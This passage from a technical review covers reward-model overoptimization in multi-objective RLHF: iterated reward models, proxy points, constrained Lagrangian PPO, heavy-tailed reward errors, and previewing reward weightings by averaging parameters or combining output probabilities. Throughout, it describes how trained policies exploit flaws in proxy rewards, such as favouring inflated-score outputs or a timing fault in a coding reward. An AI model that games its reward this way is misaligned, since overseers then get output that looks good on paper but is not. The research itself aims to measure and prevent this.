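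Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, gold scores dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

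Policies were hard to fix when training continued from an overoptimized version. Each new reward model also had its own curve, so a developer who retrains one component should measure its peak again.

### The first study of combined rewards

Each component of a combined reward may stop tracking quality at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) present what they believe is the first study of this problem. They use the term "proxy point" for the value of a component beyond which quality falls.

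They trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the model's line matches the wording of the original, allowing for synonyms. The other was 1 if a classifier gave both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

They calculated the true quality score by averaging three measures of word overlap with the reference line and three of diversity, such as vocabulary size. They chose these measures so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, and say that they did not aim to model human preferences. Their sample outputs show that the score can differ widely from those preferences. When a patient complained of a sore throat and headache, a reply asking about fever scored 0.70, and one that began "What's wrong with your food?" scored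 0.67.

The researchers first trained on the intent and METEOR rewards separately, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. Each time, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then plotted the evaluation scores from all the runs against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface to the points. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the two proxy points, the reward values where the evaluation score had peaked when training on each reward alone.

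The position of that maximum is uncertain. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has at least 66 coefficients, to about 200 data points from ten runs with 20 evaluations each. All of those points lie along the paths of runs that optimized a single reward. They hid the parts of the surface with too little data, but they note that the maximum is a feature of the fitted surface and that no individual run reached it.

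### Does correlation move the proxy points?

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the rewards significantly affects their proxy points, but they studied only one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation. They inferred the effect from the position of the joint maximum, which could have moved for another reason.

Suppose m and i are the gains in two reward components, and quality is

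m + i − m² − i² + m·i

If training raises m and leaves i at zero, quality peaks at m = 0.5. If it raises both, quality peaks when each is 1. Both proxy points double even though the rewards are uncorrelated, because the last term makes each component more valuable when the other is high.

Correlation between the components can also shift a proxy point. Without the last term, quality is highest when both components are at 0.5. But if training on m also raises i half as fast, quality in that run peaks at m = 0.6. The surface in the GPT-2 study could reflect either mechanism or both.

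When Moskovitz and colleagues used proxy points as training targets, points measured jointly led to better evaluation scores than points measured separately. A developer who measures proxy points one component at a time may therefore choose the wrong targets for a combined reward. The study tested only two rewards on one small model, so it can't show how large this error usually is or whether it grows with the correlation between rewards.

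Nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model, or a test that varies the correlation. Researchers could easily build the correlation test from a gold reward model. They would add random errors to its scores to make two components, vary only how strongly the errors correlate, and train on each pair.

### Why shared errors matter

There is still a good reason to expect correlation to matter. Suppose two components measure the same quality, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average has variance

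(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two reward components halves the error variance if their errors are independent and have equal variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, 95% of the variance remains. Adding more components doesn't help much, since averaging ten with that correlation still leaves 91%.

Gao and colleagues derive what such errors cost when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. For each extra point of measured reward, the expected gain in quality is

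variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The table applies this to an average of two components, where quality and each component's error all have a variance of 1. A single component would give 0.50.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Quality gained per point of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The correlation between components' errors also determines how much reweighting can help or hurt. Shifting all the weight to one of two equally weighted components doubles the error variance if their errors are independent, but raises it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

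The relevant correlation is between the reward components' errors. Two good measures of quality should have correlated scores anyway, because both track the same thing. To isolate the errors, a developer needs trusted quality ratings for a sample of responses. The developer can then predict each component's score from those ratings and check whether the differences between actual and predicted scores rise and fall together.

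Reward models that share training data or a starting model are likely to share errors. Li and colleagues say this is why averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from all rounds worked only slightly better than using the latest one, although it helped more when the reward models were larger.

In Gao and colleagues' formula, quality keeps rising with the reward, but more slowly, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why quality eventually falls. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

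### Errors with heavy tails

Occasional enormous errors in a reward are more dangerous than frequent small ones. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward while staying as close as desired to the reference model in KL divergence. The policy's true quality may be no better than the reference model's.

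Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but gives slightly more probability to a few responses with extremely inflated scores. Because these scores are so large, a tiny increase in probability is enough to raise the average score.

A small reward weight offers little protection, because a heavy-tailed error multiplied by 0.01 is still heavy-tailed. The table compares a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. For each, it gives a KL divergence sufficient to raise the weighted reward by 2 through errors alone. With the heavy-tailed error, the policy gets this increase by favoring responses with errors above one million.

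| Reward weight | KL divergence, normal error | KL divergence, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.002 |

Cutting the weight to 0.01 makes the penalty for exploiting the normal error far larger than the gain, but exploiting the heavy-tailed error still carries almost no penalty. Favoring even more extreme responses would reduce that penalty further.

These results show that certain policies exist, but training may never find those policies. A response with a probability of one in a trillion almost certainly won't appear in any batch. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. They acknowledge that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality.

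Their measurements were fairly reassuring. On 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scores from the public reward model Starling looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Learned reward models may therefore be less of a concern than handwritten scores with no upper limit. Suppose a coding reward gives 1 point for a correct program and adds a speedup ratio with a weight of 0.01. In a group of 16 programs, half are correct, and a timing fault gives one wrong program a speedup of 1,000 while the other ratios are close to zero. That program earns 10 points. GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.79, the other wrong programs −0.48, and every correct program −0.05. Dividing by the group's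 standard deviation limits the outlier's advantage, but the update still makes all the correct programs less likely. Capping the ratio at a sensible maximum would prevent this.

### Turning proxy points into constraints

Fixed weights only influence where each component ends up. Moskovitz and colleagues instead make each proxy point a target and let training find the weights. The policy must stay as close as possible to the reference model while its average scores S1 and S2 meet the targets θ1 and θ2. The method combines these requirements into

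−KL(policy, reference model) + μ1·(S1 − θ1) + μ2·(S2 − θ2)

The numbers μ1 and μ2 are Lagrange multipliers, which act as reward weights that change during training. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the code measures each component's average score.
2. If a component is below its target, its multiplier rises in proportion to the gap. If it is above, the multiplier falls.
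3. A squashing function turns each multiplier into a weight between −1 and 1, which keeps the weights from swinging too far.
4. The code computes a separate advantage for closeness to the reference model and for each component, adds them using the current weights, and updates the policy with PPO.

If METEOR reaches 0.25 when its target is 0.23, its weight falls with each update. If the score stays too high, the weight eventually becomes negative and training pushes METEOR back down. When both components are on target, the weights stop changing.

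The developer knows in advance what the component averages will be if training succeeds. The ideal solution is also the optimum for some set of fixed weights, by the KL formula derived earlier, so the method can be seen as a search for the weights that produce the chosen scores. Behavior that no component measures is just as hard to forecast as before.

### Results of the constrained methods

Moskovitz and colleagues tried several versions, each with five seeds. For ordinary PPO, they used the best fixed weights from ten tuning runs, the same number of runs they used to find the proxy points.

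| Method | What training aims for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | the highest weighted sum, with a KL limit | worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | both scores close to target, using fixed weights | worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | the highest weighted sum, with neither score above target | unstable multipliers, weaker results |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the reference model, with both scores at or above target | second best, overshot the intent target |
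| ξ-PPO | closeness to the reference model, with both scores on target | slightly the best at the end |

Lowering both targets by 10% made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score. Raising both by 10% also made the final result worse, because the policy kept optimizing the rewards after they had stopped being useful.

When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO held its evaluation score better than PPO did. But one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual length, and that run's METEOR score fell below the target. The standard mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the policies over training, so the final policy can still be oscillating. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method designed to make the final policy converge.

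The main practical obstacle is that every version needs some true quality scores. In the GPT-2 study these were automatic and nearly free. For a chat assistant, a developer would have to pause training to collect human ratings, or rely on a judge model that makes its own errors. The fitted surface kept its basic shape when Moskovitz and colleagues used 5 evaluations per run instead of 20, which suggests that a few checks may be enough. But each check on a chat model would still need enough ratings to detect a small decline.

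### Searching for proxy points within one run

Finding the proxy points took ten runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs no gradients, starting with three pairs of targets near the untrained model's scores. They trained the policy to reach each pair in turn and measured the evaluation score there. The search then dropped the worst pair and tried a new one on the opposite side of the other two, moving further out if the score improved and closer in if it didn't.

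The run took 256,000 steps, which is twice the normal length but far less than the 1.4 million or so steps needed for ten tuning runs and a final run of ordinary PPO. The search reached strong evaluation scores, although it sometimes settled on a local maximum of the fitted surface instead of the highest point. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so one of the first three pairs might already have been reasonable.

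They also added BLEU, another measure of word overlap, as a third reward. Over three seeds, the search beat tuned PPO while using a third as many total training steps. However, BLEU is also one of the six measures in their evaluation score, so this is a weaker test of whether the method stops at the right point when the rewards and the true goal differ.

### Constraints on larger models

Li and colleagues adapted the Lagrangian method to GRPO and tested it on newer Qwen3 models, with correctness in mathematics as the main reward. The second reward went either to answers under 200 tokens or to any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

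| Model and second reward | Correctness only | Lagrangian version | Second reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.140 | 0.453 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.222 | 0.581 |
| 1.7B, negative answer | 0.481 | 0.035 | 0.494 |
| 4B, negative answer | 0.634 | 0.040 | 0.632 |

The Lagrangian version failed in all four cases. With the brevity reward, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens. Giving the second reward only for correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did with length, avoided most of the damage.

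This is evidence against using Lagrange multipliers as an automatic safeguard, but it doesn't directly test the original method, because Li and colleagues combined the rewards into one number before GRPO normalized it, while Moskovitz and colleagues added separately computed advantages. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that a larger multiplier reliably enforces its constraint more strongly only when the code sums the advantages.

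The type of constraint also matters, because a minimum rate of short answers doesn't stop every answer from becoming short, while an exact target of, say, 50% would push the rate back down if it went higher. A fair test on these models would use separate advantages and exact targets taken from measured proxy points.

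## Previewing a new weighting by averaging model parameters

Testing a new set of reward weights normally takes a new training run. A developer can instead train one model on each reward component, then average the models' parameters in different proportions to get a rough preview of different weightings. With three components, this takes three training runs, no matter how many weightings the developer wants to see.

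Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed this method and tested it on text, images and simulated robots.

### How the averaging works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Make one copy of a shared starting model for each component, and train each copy on that component alone. The trained copies are called experts.
2. Choose coefficients λ1, λ2 and so on that are not negative and sum to 1. Multiply every parameter of each expert by its coefficient and add the results, which gives a model with parameters λ1·θ1 + λ2·θ2 + …
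3. Sample responses from this averaged model and score them on every component. Repeat with other coefficients, which takes no further training.

Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that performs badly. But when networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, their parameters stay much closer together, and performance often remains good all along the straight line between them. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity.

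Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. Their connectivity hypothesis is that an averaged model scores at least as well on each component as the average of the experts' scores. With S_k(θ) as the average score on component k of a model with parameters θ, this means

S_k(λ1·θ1 + λ2·θ2) ≥ λ1·S_k(θ1) + λ2·S_k(θ2)

If one expert scores 0.8 for helpfulness and the other 0.4, an even average of the two should score at least 0.6.

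The Pareto hypothesis of Rame and colleagues is that the averaged models, λ1·θ1 + λ2·θ2, trace the whole Pareto front as λ varies, covering every best available trade-off between S1 and S2. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, so they compared the averaged models with models trained on mixed rewards.

### Tests on summaries and a walking robot

The main text experiments used an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news stories or Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness, and another scored faithfulness to the source. Rame and colleagues trained an expert on each reward with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.05, then compared the parameter-averaged models with models trained on (1 − μ)·r1 + μ·r2 for several values of μ.

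They measured each front by its hypervolume, which here is the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Summaries of | Averaged experts | Models trained on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging the models from two training runs gave results close to those of many runs, about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit. The averaged models also wrote coherent text. The perplexity of their summaries, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, fell between the values for the two experts.

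A test with a simulated humanoid is closer to an ordinary reweighting. The reward was the robot's speed minus α times a penalty on large movements, and one expert was trained with α = 0 and the other with α = 1. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the experts' scores, as the connectivity hypothesis predicts. A model trained with α = 0.5 did slightly better than the averaged models.

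### A matching front can still give a wrong forecast

Hypervolume doesn't depend on which λ produced which point. Suppose a λ of 0.3 gives the same scores as training with a reward weight of 0.6. The fronts from averaging and training could still match perfectly, but a forecaster who set λ to 0.6 to preview that training run would make a bad prediction. Two models with the same average scores may also respond differently to particular prompts, or differ in behavior that no reward component measures.

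In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a user's reward weights from choices between pairs of responses, then use those weights as averaging coefficients. To prove that the resulting model is the best average for that user, they have to assume that the best coefficients equal the reward weights. They warn that accurate weights alone don't guarantee the intended trade-off.

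Setting λ equal to the reward weight sometimes works. In an image-captioning test by Rame and colleagues, it came close to the best available average for every weighting they tried. The two rewards, BLEU1 and ROUGE, both measure word overlap with reference captions. The fronts from averaging and mixed-reward training had the same hypervolume, 0.140.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example where it fails. A model has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

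r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The table adds the scores that follow from the example, along with the best possible average of the two experts.

| Model, for equal reward weights | x, y | r1 | r2 | Mean of r1 and r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both rewards | 2, −0.6 | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| Average with λ at 0.5 | 2, 0 | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
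| Best average, with λ at 0.71 on expert 2 | 2.43, −0.43 | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |

An even average of the experts' parameters predicts that equal reward weights will favor the first component, but training with equal reward weights favors the second. Choosing a better λ removes most of this error. The rest remains because the trained optimum isn't on the line between the experts' parameters.

### Choosing λ for a given reward weight

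Rame and colleagues derive the best λ for a simplified case with two rewards. They assume that each reward is quadratic, which means that it falls with the square of the distance from its own expert, though it may fall faster for some parameters than for others. If μ is the reward weight on component 2, the best coefficient on expert 2 is

λ = μ·Δ2 / ((1 − μ)·Δ1 + μ·Δ2)

Here Δ1 is expert 1's lead over expert 2 on component 1, and Δ2 is expert 2's lead over expert 1 on component 2. In the example from Xie and colleagues, Δ1 is 8 and Δ2 is 20, so λ is 0.71, as shown in the table.

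The formula needs only the two experts' scores on both rewards. In the Mistral experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, switching experts changed the helpfulness score by 16.73 points and the harmlessness score by 24.82. For equal weights on these raw scores, the formula gives the harmlessness expert a 60% share of the average. Nobody has checked that figure against a trained model, but it is probably a better first guess than 50%.

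Reward scale affects the best λ because Δ1 and Δ2 are in the units of their rewards. If the two gaps start out equal and a developer rescores component 2 out of 10 instead of out of 1, the best λ for equal weights rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The forecaster should therefore measure both gaps in the units the planned run will use. For GDPO, that means first dividing each score by its typical spread within a prompt.

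An expert that stopped training early also distorts the preview. Suppose the starting model is at (0, 0), component 1 is best at (1, 0) and component 2 at (0, 1), and each reward falls with squared distance. Training on equal weights would reach (0.5, 0.5). If the expert for component 2 stopped halfway, at (0, 0.5), averaging the two experts evenly gives (0.5, 0.25). The best λ, 0.6, gives only (0.4, 0.3), so no choice of λ can make up for the missing training.

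In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) measured how much weighted total reward a language model loses when λ equals the reward weights. They averaged LLaMA-2-7B experts in many proportions and picked the best λ for each prompt. This raised the total by up to 13.1% on a task that trades off helpfulness against safety, and by up to 24.7% on news summaries.

Those figures overstate the error from using one fixed λ. When all the weight is on one component, setting λ equal to the weights selects that component's expert, yet picking λ per prompt still gained up to 6.4% on the safety task and 19.0% on summaries. Some of the gain therefore comes from adapting to each prompt, and some probably from choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

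Kong and colleagues point out that a risky prompt may need more weight on the harmlessness expert than a safe one does. This matters for a forecast because training on a mixed reward can teach the model to handle the two kinds of prompt differently, while a preview uses the same λ for both.

### Why averaging works, and what it leaves out

When two experts are close together, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same outputs as averaging their predictions. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

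The quadratic theory also gives an upper bound on how much reward the best average loses compared with the true optimum. The bound depends on M, the largest ratio between how sharply the two rewards respond to the same parameter. If M is 1, the best average is optimal. With equal weights and Δ1 = Δ2 = Δ, the loss is at most 3% of Δ when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. Averaging loses reward because it applies one λ to every parameter, even where a different mixture would give more reward. Nobody knows M for a large language model, so the bound is more useful for explaining why the method works than for predicting its error in a particular case.

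Averaging also can't reveal problems that arise only when a model trains on several rewards at once. In the runs by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, easy format and length rewards displaced accuracy. That competition doesn't occur when each expert trains on a single reward, so the experts' average could look much better than the model that training would produce. Averaging can still help diagnose a failed run, because if the average beats the trained model on the weighted total, the run missed its optimum.

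Sudden switches are hard to preview too, because an averaged model's probabilities change smoothly with λ.

### Opposed rewards

Averaging works less well when the rewards conflict. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that training on METEOR lowered the other scores, and that mixed-reward training beat averaging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Averaging also did worse for image generation when they added a reward inversely correlated with image quality.

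The connectivity hypothesis guarantees little in such cases. An even average of the two Mistral experts could score as low as 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness and still satisfy it, although the untrained model scored 2.33 and 1.78. In a similar case, Rame and colleagues trained three experts to locate small, medium or large objects in images. An even average of them only matched the starting model, though mixed-reward training did no better.

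To reduce this problem, Xie and colleagues train every expert on a mixture of all the rewards. One expert might use weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.6. To preview weights of 0.55 and 0.45, they would put 75% of the average on the first expert and 25% on the second, because

0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.55

In the two-parameter example, an even average of these experts is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the trained optimum. For LLaMA-2-7B models balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, this approach raised hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24 (higher is better, because Xie and colleagues measure it from a poor reference point). They also moved the averaged parameters further from the starting model, so the mixed training may not account for the whole gain.

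This version suits a forecaster considering a modest change. The forecaster can train one model on each side of the planned weights, observe how both behave, and use averaging only to estimate the behavior in between.

### More experts and longer training

Adding experts to the average dilutes the contribution of each one. An expert's parameters equal the starting model's plus a change, and averaging keeps only a share λ of that change. With two equally weighted experts the share is 50%, and with 29 it is 3.4%. The dilution matters less if the experts' changes overlap, because they then reinforce each other.

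Rame and colleagues had good results with several similar rewards. An even average of five captioning experts outperformed the starting model on every metric except the one the starting model had already been trained to optimize. For a chat assistant, they averaged four experts whose reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate.

Xie and colleagues found a less favorable result with three rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. They trained T5-large, an older language model, to write long answers to questions. With two rewards at a time, averaging single-reward experts gave a higher hypervolume than mixed-reward training, sometimes only slightly, although the mixed-reward fronts contained only two or three points. With all three rewards, mixed-reward training produced the better front. This suggests that averaging gets worse as rewards are added, but with only one task,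 we can't tell whether the cause is the number of experts or the conflicts between their rewards.

Shen and colleagues averaged much larger sets of experts, with 29 for radiology summaries, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. They used language models to simulate users with different tastes, then fitted coefficients to 100 choices from each user. The fitted coefficients beat an even average in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. So λ can still steer behavior when many experts are averaged, but these comparisons don't show whether the averaged model resembles one trained on the same weights.

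The averaging code can matter as well. Many experts are low-rank adapters, which leave the original model unchanged and add the product of two small matrices, B·A, to some of its parameter matrices. Shen and colleagues average the B and A matrices separately. For two experts this gives

(½B1 + ½B2)(½A1 + ½A2) = ¼(B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1)

Each expert's own change now counts for a quarter instead of a half, and the formula adds two products that neither expert learned. If the two A matrices have stayed close to a shared starting point, the extra products compensate for most of that reduction. Otherwise, averaging B1A1 and B2A2 directly is safer.

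The evidence on longer training is fairly reassuring but limited. Rame and colleagues doubled the training for news summaries from 2 passes through the data to 4, and for captioning from 6 to 12, and averaging still worked well. Many reasoning models now train for much longer and without a KL penalty, which could move the experts' parameters much further apart. A forecaster can check whether averaging still works by scoring an equal-weight average of the experts on each component. If its score falls below the midpoint of the experts' scores, connectivity has failed and the preview isn't reliable.

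### Training one model for many trade-offs

Another option is to train a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) do this without reinforcement learning in *Rewards-in-Context*. They score each example answer, write the scores into its prompt, and train the model to reproduce the answer. The model learns which kinds of answers go with which scores, so a user can later ask for high scores. They then train it for further rounds on its own best answers. The method used about 10% of the GPU hours that mixed-reward reinforcement learning did.

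This method takes target scores as input, not reward weights, so the forecaster needs a rule for converting weights into scores. Yang and colleagues found that a linear rule usually gave poor trade-offs, and they derived better rules. Even so, Xie and colleagues found that only 6 to 8 of the method's 11 tested settings were on its own Pareto front, compared with all 11 for averaged experts. The method had the highest hypervolume on Reddit summaries and the lowest on both assistant tasks.

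Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the reward weights in the prompt. For each prompt, they draw random weights, have the model write two responses, and train it to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. With PaLM 2 models and about the same total compute, this gave better trade-offs than averaging two experts trained by reinforcement learning. Experts trained with the same preference method covered a wider range of scores, but averaging them gave worse trade-offs.

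How strongly such a model responds to its weights depends on choices that an ordinary run doesn't involve. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights, the assistant could be either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. When they drew mostly balanced weights for summarization, the model behaved much the same at every setting. Changing the weights had little effect after one pass through the summarization data but considerably more after further training, so a forecaster who tested the model too early would conclude that reweighting hardly matters.

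*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines this approach with averaging. Its method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per reward but trains them all together. Each set of weights determines both how the adapters mix and how much each reward counts in the update, so the adapters learn to work in combination. The table compares LambdaMix with putting the weights in the prompt, using Qwen3.5-9B and 11 weightings. A reversal is a step at which raising a component's weight lowers that component's score.

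| Measure | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Range of helpfulness scores | 1.931 | 0.300 |
| Range of harmlessness scores | 1.982 | 0.379 |
| Helpfulness reversals | 1 | 3 |
| Harmlessness reversals | 0 | 2 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.8735 | 0.7760 |

LambdaMix also had a higher hypervolume than averages of separately trained experts on all four models tested, both for this task and for mathematics with formatting instructions.

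A better model isn't necessarily a more accurate preview, though. Karouzos and Aletras also trained separate models at five fixed weightings, whose results are what a forecaster would be trying to predict. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the separate GDPO model scored 5.040 and 7.747. Those gaps are 28% and 37% of LambdaMix's range on each score. As a preview, LambdaMix would have overestimated both scores, although it could still have predicted the direction of a change correctly.

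### Accuracy at trade-offs not seen in training

Single-reward experts have never trained on a mixture of rewards, so averaging them always produces unseen trade-offs. The Reuters and Reddit results therefore test unseen weightings, at least for the shape of the front.

Gupta and colleagues rounded the training weights to one decimal place and tested the model at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so every test setting could also have appeared in training. Good results at those settings don't show what the model would do at 0.55, or with a weight outside the range it trained on.

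Separate experts are also easier to reuse. To preview a new component, a developer trains one more expert and averages it with the others. A model that takes weights as input would need more training on the new component. Such a model may still be worth training if users will choose their own weights after release, since the developer can then measure the finished model's behavior directly.

To test how well the conditioned model forecasts an ordinary training run, a developer could exclude all reward weights between 0.4 and 0.6 from its training, then condition it on 0.5. The developer would train a second model at 0.5 in the usual way and compare the two on individual prompts and average scores. Comparing the second model with averaged experts as well, using a λ chosen in advance, would show which preview was closer.

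## Previewing a new weighting by combining output probabilities

A forecaster who averages the experts' parameters can't be sure which coefficient λ corresponds to a given reward weight. Combining the experts' output probabilities largely avoids this problem, because the KL-penalized optimum implies a simple rule for weighting each expert.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this rule to predict the model that training on a new reward would produce, then compares the prediction with a model actually trained on that reward.

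### Why log-ratios add

An expert's log-ratio for a response is the log of the expert's probability for it minus the log of the reference model's. A log-ratio of 0.7 means that training made the response about twice as likely. If expert k has reached the KL-penalized optimum for its reward, the formula derived earlier gives

log π_k(y) − log π_ref(y) = r_k(y)/β − log Z_k

Apart from a constant, the log-ratio is the reward divided by β. A model trained on w1·r1 + w2·r2 would therefore have the log-ratio of expert 1 times w1, plus the log-ratio of expert 2 times w2, plus another constant. The constants disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, which leaves

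π_new ∝ π_ref · (π1/π_ref)^w1 · (π2/π_ref)^w2

The formula uses the reward weights directly as exponents. If the experts are exact optima that share a reference model and a β, the result is also exact. In contrast, even the best average of their parameters can miss the trained optimum.

Suppose a reply is a single token, and the two experts have these probabilities:

| Token | Reference | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Log-ratio 1 | Log-ratio 2 | Sum |
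|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| Maybe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −0.29 |

With both weights at 1, "Yes" gets 0.50 · exp(−0.51), or 0.30. "Maybe" gets 0.45 and "No" gets 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives the probabilities in the first row below.

| Weights | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
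| 1 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

As in KL-penalized training, the last two rows differ even though their weights have the same ratio.

### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of combining single-reward experts, which they called multi-objective decoding, in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The user picks weights that sum to 1, so the reference model cancels out of the formula. At each step, the code picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. The experts only need to share a tokenizer, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter model with two 13-billion-parameter ones.

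In tests on LLaMA-2-7B with helpfulness, harmlessness and humor weighted equally, combining output probabilities gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging parameters. On Reddit summaries, the combined models generally offered better trade-offs than models retrained for each weighting. Retraining did better for the trade-off between harmlessness and humor. When the combined models are used to predict the results of retraining, both differences are prediction errors.

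The rule can also handle negative weights. With weights of 5 and −4 on two experts, the combined model still wrote sentences in response to a harmful request, while the parameter-averaged model repeated one word.

### How PoEM works

PoEM adds a way to find the weights when a developer has only a new scoring function, along with a check on whether the preview is likely to work. It has five steps:

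1. Collect a calibration set of prompts with several responses each. The responses come from the reference model, or from the experts if those have moved far from it. Score every response with the new reward.
2. Compute each expert's log-ratio for every response. Within each prompt, subtract the average from the scores and from the log-ratios. This removes anything that depends only on the prompt, including the constants in the formula.
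3. Find the weights α that make β · (α1 · log-ratio 1 + α2 · log-ratio 2 + …) match the scores as closely as possible. The method is ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Test the fit on prompts left out of step 3. The coverage score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared centered scores, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average.
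5. If coverage is high enough, generate text. For each token, add the weighted log-ratios to the reference model's log-probability, rescale, and choose the next token.

If the experts' original scoring functions are available, step 3 can use their scores in place of the log-ratios.

In the three-token example, suppose β is 0.1 and a new reward gives 0.05 to "Maybe" and 0 to the other tokens. Fitting to one response of each kind gives weights of 0.72 and 0.57. The combined model then gives "Yes" 0.42, "Maybe" 0.41 and "No" 0.17, which is the exact optimum for the new reward, even though neither expert trained on it. The fit was almost certain to succeed because three centered scores contain only two independent differences and there are two weights to adjust. The coverage score therefore has to come from prompts that the regression didn't use.

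In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, about 100 prompts with four responses each were enough to estimate the weights. Centering within prompts mattered a lot for experts trained with GRPO. Without it, weights fitted to one response for each of 320 prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 (1 would mean the same proportions) to those from the full calibration set.

A developer who only wants to change the weights on existing components can skip the regression and use the planned weights directly.

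### Tests on mathematics and tool calling

The test closest to an ordinary reweighting used mathematics problems. Hamidieh and colleagues started from Qwen3-0.6B and trained one expert on correctness and another on length. The length reward was 1 for responses up to 433 tokens, the reference model's median response length, and fell steadily to 0 at 866. They then trained separate models on mixtures of the two rewards, with correctness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the remaining weight on length.

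In four attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert could be off by 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

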